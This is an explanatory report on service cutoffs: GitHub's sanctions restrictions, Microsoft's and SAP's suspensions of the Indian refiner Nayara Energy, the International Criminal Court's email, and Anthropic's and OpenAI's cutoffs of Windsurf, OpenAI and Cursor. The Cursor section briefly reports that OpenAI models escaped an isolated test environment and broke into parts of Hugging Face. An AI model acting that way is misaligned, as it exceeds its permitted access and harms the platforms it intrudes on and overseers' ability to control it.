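Friedman said the restrictions depended on people's residence and location, not their nationality or heritage. So an Iranian in Berlin should have kept full access, while a German living in Tehran should have lost it. But GitHub infers location from IP addresses and payment records, which can be misleading. Under its policy, even a trip to a sanctioned region may affect an account, although GitHub may restore it after the user leaves. GitHub may also restrict a whole organisation if its key people or membership have strong enough ties to a sanctioned place.

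OFAC knew about this weakness long before 2019. In 2004 it first published guidance for online payment firms, which is now part of its *Compliance for Internet, Web Based Activities, and Personal Communications*. The guidance calls IP blocking effective but incomplete, because blocks of addresses can move from one place to another, and advises firms to collect proper identification from customers. That would be expensive for a site with millions of free users, and demanding identity documents from people living under repressive governments also carries risks.

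Users whom GitHub had placed in the wrong country could appeal through a form. Friedman said the company could lift a mistaken restriction "within hours", which is faster than most remedies in a provider's contract. But users had to show that GitHub had the facts wrong, and showing that their work was harmless was not enough. Kashkin, who did live in Crimea, told ZDNet that he saw no point in appealing.

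### Whether they could get their code back

GitHub would not let developers download restricted private repositories, which was a problem for those who had no copies of their own. According to GitHub's *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019), they could recover the contents by making the repository public and then using it like any other public repository.

Under GitHub's current policy, only free individual accounts can recover a private repository by making it public. They can do so only for non-commercial use, and the user cannot reverse the change. A freelancer whose private repository held a client's program could recover it only by showing it to everyone, including the client's competitors. Any passwords in the repository would become public too. This is perverse as security policy, because the owner could not download the file privately, yet the Iranian government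 could read it once the owner published it. The policy follows from the exceptions for communication and published information, which are easier to apply to public code.

When GitHub suspended some Russian accounts in 2022, it also damaged other people's projects. According to Kula and Treude's *In War and Peace* (2022), the suspensions removed every comment, bug report and proposed code change those users had posted, including in projects that belonged to others. The maintainers of those projects were not under sanctions and got no warning. GitHub later restored the material.

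### The licence for Iran

On January 5, 2021, GitHub announced that OFAC had granted it a specific licence for Iran. The licence covered all of GitHub's cloud services, "private and public, free and paid", for individuals and organisations (GitHub, *Advancing developer freedom*, 2021). GitHub began to reinstate the restricted accounts a little over 17 months after the first complaints. Sanctioned individuals and certain government officials remained excluded.

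MSPoweruser reported that Friedman wrote that GitHub had made its case to OFAC "over the course of two years". If that is accurate, GitHub began doing so around January 2019, about six months before it restricted the accounts. Even if the law prevented GitHub from warning individual users, it had time to publish general advice to back up private code.

GitHub needed time, lawyers and technical staff to get the licence. Amir Rashidi, an internet security expert at the human rights organisation Miaan Group, described the effort in the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021). GitHub had to persuade OFAC that access was essential to people in Iran, although only a small group of professionals used it directly. Rashidi thought this set a useful precedent for other professional tools. But few small companies could afford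 to do the same, and large ones such as Google, Amazon and DigitalOcean were still refusing to sell cloud services to Iranians. He blamed their refusal on over-compliance, which he said vague rules encouraged.

Rashidi's main argument was that the restrictions hurt the people the US claimed to be helping. OFAC had exempted communication tools because they were valuable to civil society in repressive countries. When American providers withdrew anyway, Iranians turned to domestic services that their government could monitor. Rashidi added that a country with its own hosting and cloud services is more likely to shut off the global internet, because it can do so with less disruption to its banks and public offices. He is an advocate and offered no measurements, but it is plausible that a dissident could be worse off.

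A licence also does not require other companies to process payments. GitHub uses outside payment processors, which may refuse payments from Iran, so an Iranian developer may be entitled to a paid account but unable to buy one.

### What happened to developers' activity

To measure the damage, Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities*, collected yearly activity totals for 156,493 users in eight places. Iran, Crimea, Cuba and Syria were under restrictions, and Russia, Greece, Kenya and Hong Kong served as comparisons.

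Growth in activity slowed in three of the four restricted places in 2019. Average growth fell from 75.8% in 2018 to 3.1% in Crimea, from 45.2% to 35.5% in Syria, and from 150% to 141% in Cuba. It rose from 40.7% to 152.3% in Iran, and also rose in all four comparison places. The large drop in Crimea is based on only 200 users, and the restrictions began in late July, so they covered less than half of 2019. In 2020, the first full calendar year under the restrictions, growth increased everywhere.

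The researchers then followed 5,743 Iranian users who had registered before the end of 2019. About 34% of them (1,947) stopped contributing during the restrictions, and almost 96% of those returned afterwards. Another 3,748 contributed both during and after the restrictions. Fan and colleagues say these users found a way around the sanctions, but many may not have needed to, because GitHub had left public repositories open.

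The return rate is much less informative than it looks, because the researchers excluded everyone who made no contributions in 2022, a year after GitHub restored service in Iran. An Iranian developer who left in 2019 and never came back could not appear in the sample, so the study cannot show how many people GitHub lost permanently. The 34% figure is more useful, although some of those users would have taken a break anyway, and the study gives no comparable figure for Greece or Kenya. The study also does not measure the harm to a firm that lost its private repositories but continued to post public code.

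### Seven years later

A developer's access in 2026 depends mostly on what Washington has decided about the territory since.

| Territory | GitHub's service after July 2019 | GitHub's policy in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Public repositories, no private or paid services | All cloud services, free and paid |
| Syria | Public repositories, no private or paid services | Private and paid services available again |
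| Cuba | Mainly free services and public repositories | Cloud services generally available, free and paid |
| Crimea | Public repositories, no private or paid services | Free public repositories, not for commercial use |
| Donetsk and Luhansk | Not on the list of restricted places | Same limits as Crimea |
| North Korea | Mainly free services and public repositories | No service |

Syrians waited about six years for GitHub to restore private and paid services. The US eased its sanctions in 2025, first through a general licence and then by ending the countrywide programme. In September the Commerce Department, which handles export controls, created its own exception for Syria, according to The New Arab's *Apple products, App Store return to Syria amid US sanctions easing* (2025). GitHub announced the return of the services that month and said accounts would change within a week. Other providers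 took longer. Syrian users were still asking GitHub's competitor GitLab for full access after the US government had removed its Syrian sanctions regulations, as shown in the GitLab forum post *Request to Restore Full GitLab Access for Users in Syria*.

The Iran licence does not help developers in Crimea, who have had no similar relief. GitHub says it is still seeking similar licences for other regions. Today, someone in Kashkin's position there can maintain an open-source game launcher but cannot keep a private repository or run a paid project.

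The US government has since allowed other providers to offer Iranians much of what GitHub had to negotiate permission to offer. In 2022, during protests over the death of Mahsa Amini and internet blackouts in Iran, the Treasury issued a broader general licence, which GitHub welcomed as a way for other platforms to serve Iranians. OFAC wrote it into the regulations in 2024. The current text, reproduced in *OFAC IRAN ITSR 31 CFR 560.540*, refers to "communications" rather than only personal communications, and it names collaboration platforms and supporting cloud services. Providers can no longer cite the old wording as a reason to block all of Iran, though they may still fear the penalties.

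This general licence matters more now that specific ones have become very hard to get. On September 10, 2026, OFAC announced in *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) that it would deny applications for specific licences involving Iran by default, with exceptions for cases such as risks to life. It also announced that an individual had agreed to pay $1,427,230 to settle a case over consulting for an Iranian software company and other dealings with Iran. A provider that applied today with the case GitHub made in 2019 would probably be refused. The general internet licence was not among the five that OFAC suspended in August, so GitHub may be able to rely on it for many of its Iranian users if its own licence lapses.

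## Why did Microsoft suspend an Indian refiner under European sanctions?

GitHub restricted its users to comply with the law of its own country. Its owner, Microsoft, had a much less obvious legal duty in July 2025, when it suspended the email and other online services of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner. The European Union had sanctioned Nayara, but the United States and India had not. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, just before a Delhi court was due to hear Nayara's complaint, and the court never decided whether the suspension was lawful.

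### The refinery and the sanctions

Nayara, formerly Essar Oil, runs a refinery at Vadinar, on the coast of Gujarat in western India. The refinery can process 400,000 barrels of crude oil a day, about 8% of India's refining capacity. The company also has more than 6,000 filling stations, about 7% of the national total. Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns 49.13% of Nayara, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*. Kesani, an investment vehicle owned by a Russian investment group and a subsidiary of Italy's Mareterra Group, holds an equal stake. S&P Global (2025) reported that, by late July, 72% of the crude the refinery had received that year was Russian.

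The EU listed Nayara on July 18, in its 18th package of sanctions over Russia's war in Ukraine. The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called the plant "the biggest Rosneft refinery in India" in a post quoted in Outlook Business' *EU Sanctions Nayara's Gujarat Refinery in Russia Crackdown*. The package froze the assets of 55 more people and organisations and entered into force on July 19, according to *EU adopts 18th package of restrictive measures against Russia*, a summary by the law firm Arendt. That gave the companies bound by it one day to comply.

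According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation implementing Regulation (EU) No 269/2014* (2025), prepared in June, the EU sanctioned Nayara because it runs an important refinery, is 49% owned by Rosneft, and refines a lot of Russian crude, and because the energy sector earns the Russian government substantial revenue. The EU did not accuse Nayara of smuggling or of evading earlier sanctions. Rosneft (2025) called the listing illegal and said that it did not control Nayara, which had an independent board. That may be true, but the EU's stated ground was Nayara's business, which would be the same under any owner.

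India's government said it did not subscribe to unilateral sanctions, which a country or bloc adopts without the United Nations. It condemned the European sanctions as extraterritorial, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Rystad*.

### The week without Microsoft

Reports disagree about when the services stopped. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* cites Reuters' sources for a date that works out to Tuesday, July 22, four days after the listing. Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025), a story from the news agency Press Trust of India, gives Monday, July 28. The earlier date is more likely, because Nayara's lawyers were already arguing the case in court on the 28th, and the later date would have left them less than a day to draft a petition and get a hearing. If the services stopped on July 22, the outage lasted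 eight days.

Employees lost access to their Outlook email and their accounts on Teams, Microsoft's messaging service. Nayara said that Microsoft was also blocking access to "its own data, proprietary tools, and products", although Nayara had paid for the licences in full. Paying for a licence does little to protect a customer's access when the login and the data are on the provider's servers. Nayara also complained that Microsoft had acted without notice or consultation and had left it no way to appeal.

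Nayara turned to Rediff, a Mumbai company that sells email services to businesses. Rediff could let employees email each other again, but it could not recover their old messages from Microsoft's cloud. A refiner's old messages may include the agreed terms for cargoes already at sea. Nayara needed the replacement only briefly, because Microsoft restored email, Teams and the other services at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, July 30.

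### What the sanctions did to the oil business

Nayara had larger problems that month than its software. Shipowners and oil traders began to avoid the company, and buyers cancelled pickups at its port, according to WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025). A refinery that cannot ship its fuel has to store it, and must slow down once its tanks are full. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* attributed the cut in operations at Vadinar to a lack of storage and to vessel owners who wanted to end their contracts. Nayara also changed its chief executive in July.

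None of these reports attributes lower production to the loss of email. Nayara's own statements about the harm are hard to reconcile. Its lawyers told the court on July 28 that the company was "immensely prejudiced", but two days later the company announced that there had been "no disruption to business continuity" and that its data was intact. Nayara had reason to stress the damage in court, where it was asking for an emergency order, and to play it down in public because shippers were leaving. Most likely, the cutoff was a serious nuisance to an office already dealing with a crisis, and Nayara got its email back before the problem grew worse.

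### Whom the European rule binds

Nayara mainly argued that neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft, an American company, to stop serving it. That was correct in July 2025, but a company must also obey the law of other places where it does business.

EU Regulation 269/2014, adopted in March 2014 as Russia was annexing Crimea, freezes the assets of everyone on its list. It also bars anyone subject to it from making "funds or economic resources" available to them, directly or indirectly. Economic resources include intangible assets that a listed company could use to obtain money, goods or services. A software licence arguably fits that definition. It is less clear that an email service does, because the ban does not mention services in general.

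The regulation applies within the EU, to EU citizens and EU-registered companies wherever they are, and to any company for business done "in whole or in part" within the EU. Microsoft has staff and servers in many countries, so the regulation may apply to some parts of the company but not others.

| Part of Microsoft | Would the EU rule bind it? |
|---|---|
| The Indian subsidiary that supplied Nayara | No, unless part of the business took place in the EU |
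| The parent company in the United States | Only for business done at least partly in the EU |
| Irish and other European subsidiaries | Yes, wherever they operate |
| Data centres in the EU | Yes, for whatever runs on them |
| Employees who are EU citizens | Yes, personally, even if they work in Seattle or Hyderabad |

Suppose Nayara's mailboxes were on servers in India, but a team in Dublin maintained the login system. Microsoft's Indian company could say that it had sold an Indian service to an Indian customer, but the Dublin team would still have to ask whether it was helping to supply a sanctioned company. In its statement on restoring the service, Microsoft did not say whether any arrangement like this was involved.

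The EU maintains that its sanctions are not extraterritorial, because they bind only people and businesses with a link to the EU. This is a fair description of the legal text, and no Indian company had to stop dealing with Nayara because of the listing. But the listing still had an effect in India through Microsoft, an American supplier with a large European business.

### The case for over-compliance

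Nayara in effect accused Microsoft of over-compliance. It said the decision rested solely on Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions and came "under the guise of compliance". The trade publication WorldECR took a similar view in *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025), writing that multinational technology companies often choose caution even when they have no legal duty to stop service in every country.

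The speed of the restoration is the best evidence for this. Nayara was still on the EU's list on July 30, and the EU had not announced any change to the rules. If the law had plainly forbidden the service on July 22, it would still have forbidden it eight days later. Microsoft said only that it was "engaged in ongoing discussions with the European Union towards service continuity", which does not mean that the EU had given it permission. Microsoft may have moved the work away from its European staff and servers, received private reassurance, or decided that it had first read the rules too strictly. In any of these cases, it could have kept the service running from the start with more preparation.

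Microsoft, however, had very little time to prepare. The listing took effect the day after the EU adopted it, and working out which employees and machines handle one customer's account could easily take longer than a week. The potential penalties were also large. A 2024 EU directive on sanctions crimes requires member states to set maximum fines for serious deliberate breaches by companies at no less than 5% of worldwide turnover or €40 million. Microsoft's revenue in the year to June 2025 was about $282 billion, so 5% would be roughly $14 billion. A fine that large for providing email to a refinery would be very unlikely, but a compliance lawyer has to start from the maximum when assessing the risk.

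Regulation 269/2014 also favours suspension. Anyone who refuses in good faith to supply a listed company is protected from liability, unless the refusal was negligent. A provider that keeps supplying the company is protected only if it did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking the rules. Microsoft could hardly have claimed this once it knew of the listing. The protection for refusals applies in European courts, but an Indian judge need not honour it.

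Microsoft probably did more than the law required, but the legal risk was real. Its failure to warn Nayara is harder to defend. If its lawyers thought it was legal, Microsoft could have told Nayara on July 19 that the service was in doubt and let it copy its mail while they worked. GitHub had decided in 2019 that it could not give its users such a warning, and Microsoft may have reasoned the same way.

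### How the case ended without a ruling

Nayara brought its petition under India's Arbitration and Conciliation Act, which lets a party to an arbitration agreement ask a court for temporary protection. Even a full hearing would therefore have decided only whether Microsoft had to keep the service running until arbitrators resolved the main dispute.

Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav of the Delhi High Court issued three short orders in the case. The first, *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd* (2025), is dated July 28. He heard Nayara's lawyers that day, with nobody present for Microsoft, and told them to notify the company of a hearing two days later. He did not order Microsoft to do anything else.

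The service was back by the second hearing. Nayara's lawyers accepted that they no longer needed an urgent order but asked the Delhi High Court to continue with the main case. The judge declined. His July 30 order in *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation India Pvt Ltd & Anr* (2025) closed the case, allowed Nayara to file again if necessary, and left "all rights and contentions" open. On August 6 the court added that Nayara could send Microsoft its grievances and that Microsoft would address them.

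Nayara nevertheless announced that the court had disposed of the petition "in favour of Nayara Energy", and the press agency repeated the claim. The orders do not support it. The judge made no finding on the contract or on the reach of European sanctions, and refused the only request Nayara's lawyers were still making that day. The petition may well have led Microsoft to restore service sooner, since Microsoft did so on the morning of a hearing, but other customers cannot cite the outcome as a precedent.

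This outcome was convenient for Microsoft, because a ruling that Indian law required the service could have put it in open conflict with the EU. If the court had instead ruled that European sanctions excused the suspension, that would have alarmed large customers in India. *Nayara Energy vs Microsoft Corporation*, a column on the Indian legal site Verdictum, cites the dispute as a reason for India to strengthen its "digital sovereignty", or control over the technology it depends on.

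### SAP's turn in court

Another provider, SAP, has since had to argue the point that Microsoft avoided. SAP is a German company whose software handles accounts, orders and invoices for large businesses. It also withdrew support from Nayara in late July 2025, and Nayara sued SAP's Indian subsidiary that September.

SAP had a better excuse than Microsoft because its parent company, SAP SE, is German and so directly bound by the EU rule. According to Rediff's *Nayara vs SAP*, SAP India said that it could not provide the services without its parent's help and that the parent would risk criminal liability by helping. Nayara replied that its agreement was with an Indian company, which EU sanctions did not bind.

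SAP's cutoff also differed in that Nayara kept the software but could not get it updated or repaired. SAP withdrew maintenance, expert help, access to its marketplace and the keys that developers need to change its code. Within weeks, Nayara needed an update because India changed its goods and services tax on September 22. Nayara's lawyers said the company could not issue any invoices until someone adapted the software to the new rules, according to Bar and Bench's *Nayara Energy and SAP India*. Justice Amit Bansal still refused to grant urgent relief before SAP had replied in writing.

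Nayara then waited a year. On September 21, 2026, Justice Vikas Mahajan ordered SAP India to resume all support immediately, as Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026) reported. He provisionally found that the abrupt suspension breached the contract. The agreement gave Indian law priority over conflicting foreign rules, and SAP could not yet rely on "unproven EU sanctions" to claim that performance had become impossible. "Unproven" refers to evidence, because Indian courts treat foreign law as a fact that the party relying on it has to prove.

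The judge also gave weight to Nayara's importance when war between Iran and the United States and Israel had disrupted oil supplies. The court said the company meets about 8% of India's energy needs. This seems too high, since Nayara claims 8% of India's refining capacity, and the country also gets energy from coal, gas and other sources.

The ruling is least convincing when it finds that restoring support "poses no inconvenience" to SAP India. That is true only if SAP India can do the work alone. If the updates and keys have to come from Germany, SAP must either disobey a court in Delhi or expose people in Germany to prosecution. SAP's lawyer asked the judge to put the ruling on hold for a few weeks, but the judge declined. On November 18 the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reported an order that the software support continue despite the sanctions.

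The ruling is temporary and concerns SAP's contract, so it does not decide whether Microsoft acted lawfully. Other Indian decisions suggest that the wording of the contract will matter most. In June 2026 the Gauhati High Court considered a bank's refusal to process payments for cargo carried on ships owned by an Iranian company under US sanctions. According to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026), the court said that foreign sanctions are not automatically enforceable in India, but it accepted the bank's refusal, in part because the contract documents included terms on sanctions compliance. The two cases give providers a reason to want similar terms in their own contracts. A customer as large as Nayara may be able to refuse them, but most customers accept the standard contract.

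The sanctions around Nayara have since tightened. Lursoft's *NAYARA ENERGY LIMITED* (2025) shows that Britain sanctioned the company on October 15, 2025. A week later, the United States sanctioned Rosneft. US sanctions automatically extend to any company in which sanctioned owners together hold at least 50%, and Rosneft's stake in Nayara is just short, at 49.13%. If Rosneft bought another 1%, US law could require Microsoft to stop serving Nayara.

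### The International Criminal Court

In 2025 Microsoft also faced the reverse situation, when American sanctions affected a customer in Europe. The International Criminal Court, in The Hague, tries people accused of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. In November 2024 it issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. On February 6, 2025, President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on the court's officials. Its prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first person sanctioned, and American companies could no longer provide him with services.

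The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Members of the court's staff told the AP that Microsoft had cancelled the address. The report caused alarm in Europe, where many governments use the same software.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied in June that the company had ever ceased or suspended its services to the court. The company acknowledged that a sanctioned official had been disconnected and said it had been in contact with the court throughout that process. Smith's denial covers only services to the court as a whole, so it leaves open who disabled the official's mailbox. A customer's own administrators can disable an account in a hosted email system, so the court may have done it, perhaps because it feared that Microsoft would otherwise have to do something more drastic.

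The charge of over-compliance is weaker here than in Nayara's case. Microsoft is an American company, and Khan was personally on the American sanctions list, though the court was not. Removing his account while continuing to serve everyone else was close to the least the law required. Other suppliers were more cautious. The Associated Press found that contractors and non-governmental organisations had cut back their work for the court because they feared becoming targets themselves.

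The effect on individuals can still be severe when companies do only what the law requires. The US government added several of the court's judges to the list later in 2025. One of them, Nicolas Guillou, a French citizen, told *Le Monde* that American companies including Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts, and that the travel site Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. No French or European law prevented him from staying there.

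The EU's blocking statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with foreign sanctions that appear on a list. In 2025 the list covered American measures on Cuba and Iran but not the order against the court. Even if the order had been listed, the statute could not have given Khan a right to an account with an American company that American law barred from serving him.

The court chose instead to replace Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government, the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported in October 2025. Other European public bodies were considering similar moves. Open-source software can run on servers that the customer controls or rents from a European firm, so an order from Washington to Microsoft would no longer affect the court's email, although US sanctions would still affect the staff's bank cards and hotel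 bookings.

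## Why do AI companies cut off their rivals?

AI companies have cut off customers that competed with them or seemed about to join a competitor, without any government ordering them to. Anthropic reduced the coding tool Windsurf's access to its models in June 2025 and revoked OpenAI's access in July. In August 2026, OpenAI gave notice of a cutoff to Cursor, another coding tool, which SpaceX had just bought.

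AI companies often sell to their own competitors. Windsurf and Cursor are programs in which developers write code with help from AI models. Their makers buy access to models from several AI companies and resell it as part of a subscription. Anthropic and OpenAI supply these toolmakers and also compete with them for programmers by selling their own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. A toolmaker may also be able to see what programmers ask a model and which answers they keep, and that information would be valuable to anyone training a rival model.

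### The ban on building a competitor

Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic has expressly approved it. They also forbid reverse engineering or duplicating the services. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) quoted this wording in August 2025, and the ban remains in the terms. OpenAI has a narrower clause, which bars customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing AI models. OpenAI says that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has similar terms.

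Both clauses are aimed mainly at distillation, which American AI companies have also accused Chinese companies of using. Distilling a model costs far less than developing the same abilities independently, so the company that trained the original would in effect have paid for part of its competitor's research.

Anthropic's ban on building competing products is much broader than this. An airline that uses Claude to answer passengers' emails does not compete with Anthropic, but a coding tool that runs on Claude competes with Claude Code, so the clause, read literally, forbids it. Anthropic does not apply the clause that way, since it sells to the makers of several such tools. A toolmaker without express approval therefore depends on Anthropic's tolerance, and cannot tell from the clause how long that will last.

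### Windsurf and the takeover that never happened

In the spring of 2025, the press reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Anthropic then gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that it was withdrawing nearly all the Claude 3.x capacity it sold the company directly. Windsurf could get some capacity from other companies that run Claude, but not enough to meet demand, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Windsurf wrote before Cognition took it over.

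The American Bazaar reported that when Anthropic launched Claude 4 the month before, it did not give Windsurf direct access to the model, although it did give it to other popular coding tools, including Cursor and Cognition's Devin.

Windsurf users on the free plan or a trial lost direct access to the older Claude models. They could still use them by "bringing their own key", which meant paying Anthropic directly and entering their Anthropic API key in Windsurf. Claude Sonnet 4 was available to Windsurf's users only this way. Paying subscribers kept the older models, but Windsurf warned them of possible short-term capacity problems. It also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to encourage users to switch.

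Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity and that Anthropic's conduct would "harm many in the industry". Anthropic did not accuse Windsurf of breaking any rule. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, confirmed at a conference that week that OpenAI's reported takeover of Windsurf was the main reason for the cutoff. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes him as saying it would be "odd" for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and was waiting for new capacity from Amazon.

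The shortage was probably real, but it explains only why some customer had to get less. Anthropic chose Windsurf because of who was expected to own it. Kaplan more or less said so when he explained that Anthropic preferred customers who would be "sustainably" working with it in the future. A request sent with a user's own key also takes as much computing power as one that Windsurf pays for, so Anthropic saved capacity only to the extent that users stopped using Claude.

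The Decoder suggested that Anthropic may also have wanted to keep OpenAI from getting Claude's answers. This is plausible, since a new owner might have gained access to whatever Windsurf had stored. But copying seems unlikely to have been the main worry, because Anthropic let people keep using Claude inside Windsurf with their own keys, and Windsurf's software still had to handle those answers.

Later events also point to ownership as the reason. OpenAI never bought Windsurf. In July, Windsurf's executives and key staff went to Google, and Cognition acquired the rest of the company. By July 16, all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic may have found more computing power in those six weeks, but a simpler explanation is that OpenAI was no longer buying Windsurf.

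A supplier has an understandable reason not to strengthen a competitor, and Anthropic was frank about it. The timing is harder to defend. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed out that, as far as the public knew, Windsurf was still an independent company when Anthropic acted. Anthropic may have avoided the 30 days' notice in its standard terms by cutting Windsurf's capacity without ending the contract, or the two companies may have negotiated different terms. Either way, Windsurf had no breach to fix, and the only thing it could do to keep its supply was call off the sale of the company.

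### OpenAI loses access to Claude

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude on July 29, 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI's Access to Claude Model*, which drew on a Wired report. Anthropic spokesman Christopher Nulty said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model, in "a direct violation of our terms of service".

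Wired's sources described a somewhat different use. They said OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through the API and was comparing it with OpenAI's models. The tests covered coding, creative writing and how Claude responded to prompts about dangerous or illegal subjects such as self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse material.

Hannah Wong, OpenAI's chief communications officer, defended these tests, saying it was "industry standard to evaluate other AI systems to benchmark progress and improve safety". She said OpenAI respected Anthropic's decision but found it disappointing "considering our API remains available to them". According to Crouse, OpenAI said it had used Anthropic's API to measure progress, not to work on its own code.

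The two companies were partly discussing different uses, since Anthropic complained about Claude Code and OpenAI defended its use of the API for testing. Whether OpenAI broke the clause depends on what it did and on how broadly one reads "build". Training GPT-5 on Claude's answers would clearly have been a breach, but Anthropic did not accuse OpenAI of that in its public statement. If OpenAI's engineers used Claude Code to write some of the software behind GPT-5, they were arguably using the service to build a competing product. Comparing the two models' answers is the hardest use to classify, because it copies nothing but lets a company learn before a launch where its model is weaker than a competitor's and work on those weaknesses.

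Anthropic said it would still allow access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations". Crouse took this as a promise to OpenAI, but The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reported that Anthropic had not made clear whether OpenAI would qualify. Such an exception is also hard to enforce, because the provider sees only the questions. A set of 500 coding problems looks the same whether the customer wants a score for a safety report or a list of things to fix in its own model.

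The exception matters because outsiders learn much about a model's faults by testing it. In late August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published safety tests of each other's models, weeks after Anthropic had blocked OpenAI. OpenAI tested Claude for hallucinations (confident false statements), scheming and resistance to attempts to get around its rules. The Claude models often declined to answer when they were unsure, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. The tests suggest that the two companies could cooperate on safety while competing on products. The tests may have been finished before the cutoff, though, so they do not prove that OpenAI kept its access.

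Competition is the most convincing of the possible motives. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentioned a shortage of capacity, and safety was a reason to keep OpenAI's access open. Claude Code was ahead in programming, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI was aiming to beat its rivals there with GPT-5. But the cutoff could not have affected GPT-5 much, because OpenAI released it about a week later and had its own coding models and thousands of other tests to run. OpenAI lost a convenient tool and a point of comparison, whereas Windsurf lost part of the product it was selling.

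### Cursor changes owner

The Cursor dispute began with a change-of-control clause, which lets one side end a contract if the other side is sold. A supplier may have given a customer special prices or early access to new products after getting to know its managers. Without such a clause, a competitor could get those terms by buying the customer. This right to end the contract usually expires after a set time, so that the new owner knows whether it can rely on the contract.

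SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Anysphere, Cursor's maker, on August 14, 2026. SpaceX had absorbed xAI in February, so Cursor belonged to a company that builds models that compete with OpenAI's. OpenAI's contract gave it only a "limited time window" to cancel, and it gave notice two weeks after the sale. If it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved, it might have lost the right to cancel. It could withdraw the notice later, so giving notice was a sensible precaution even if OpenAI hoped to keep the customer.

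OpenAI gave two examples of why it did not trust the new owner. It said that Twitter, now also part of SpaceX, broke its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter in 2022. It also said that Musk had admitted under oath earlier in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The admission was about distillation. OpenAI praised Cursor's team and did not accuse Cursor itself of anything.

OpenAI treated its next model, Astra, separately and withheld it from Cursor immediately. It said that more capable models gave it "a new level of accountability" for how customers used them, and it had discussed Astra in connection with critical cyber capabilities. AI companies also had reason to be nervous because, in July, OpenAI models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety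 standoff* (2026), Astra was not involved, but OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases and giving some models to selected partners first. Withholding Astra from a distributor OpenAI did not trust was consistent with this caution.

Musk, whose company SpaceX had bought Cursor, wrote on X, "I couldn't care less," and he called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy. Shah and Kalia reported in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who had become a SpaceX executive, said he was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter. Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following SpaceX Acquisition* reported that Truell also said Cursor had treated OpenAI's platform as neutral infrastructure for years. Any company that builds on another's models has to assume something similar, but the sale showed that this assumption can fail when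 the supplier has products of its own.

Within hours, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company planned to add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. A competitor had bought Cursor, yet a year earlier Anthropic had cut off another coding tool because a competitor seemed about to buy it. Shah and Kalia note that Anthropic had a partnership with SpaceX, which may explain the difference. Anthropic also stood to win whatever business OpenAI gave up, so the offer is better evidence of its commercial position than of any general principle on selling to rivals.

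Cursor could do without its supplier more easily than Windsurf could. In July it had released a model, Grok 4.5, jointly with SpaceX's AI division and offered it on every plan. In *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, Constantin (2026) therefore thought OpenAI had less leverage than it seemed to have. Developers could also have used their own OpenAI keys in Cursor after the shutoff and paid standard prices. The cutoff would have cost OpenAI money too, since Cursor was one of the largest buyers of other companies' models.

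In the end OpenAI did not cut Cursor off. When the November 12 deadline arrived, OpenAI extended it, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) added that the deal would make Astra available to more developers and businesses. For about three months, Cursor's customers had faced a possible cutoff and gone without a new model, but they had kept the OpenAI models they already used.

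OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, and that "important technical progress" by both teams had made it possible. This fits its stated fear of copying. SpaceX still owned both Cursor and xAI in December, and Musk's record had not changed, so a promise alone would have given OpenAI no more assurance than in August. A technical barrier that keeps Cursor's records away from the people who train Grok might give it much more. But OpenAI did not describe the protections when it announced them, so outsiders cannot judge whether they or the commercial terms were the deciding factor.

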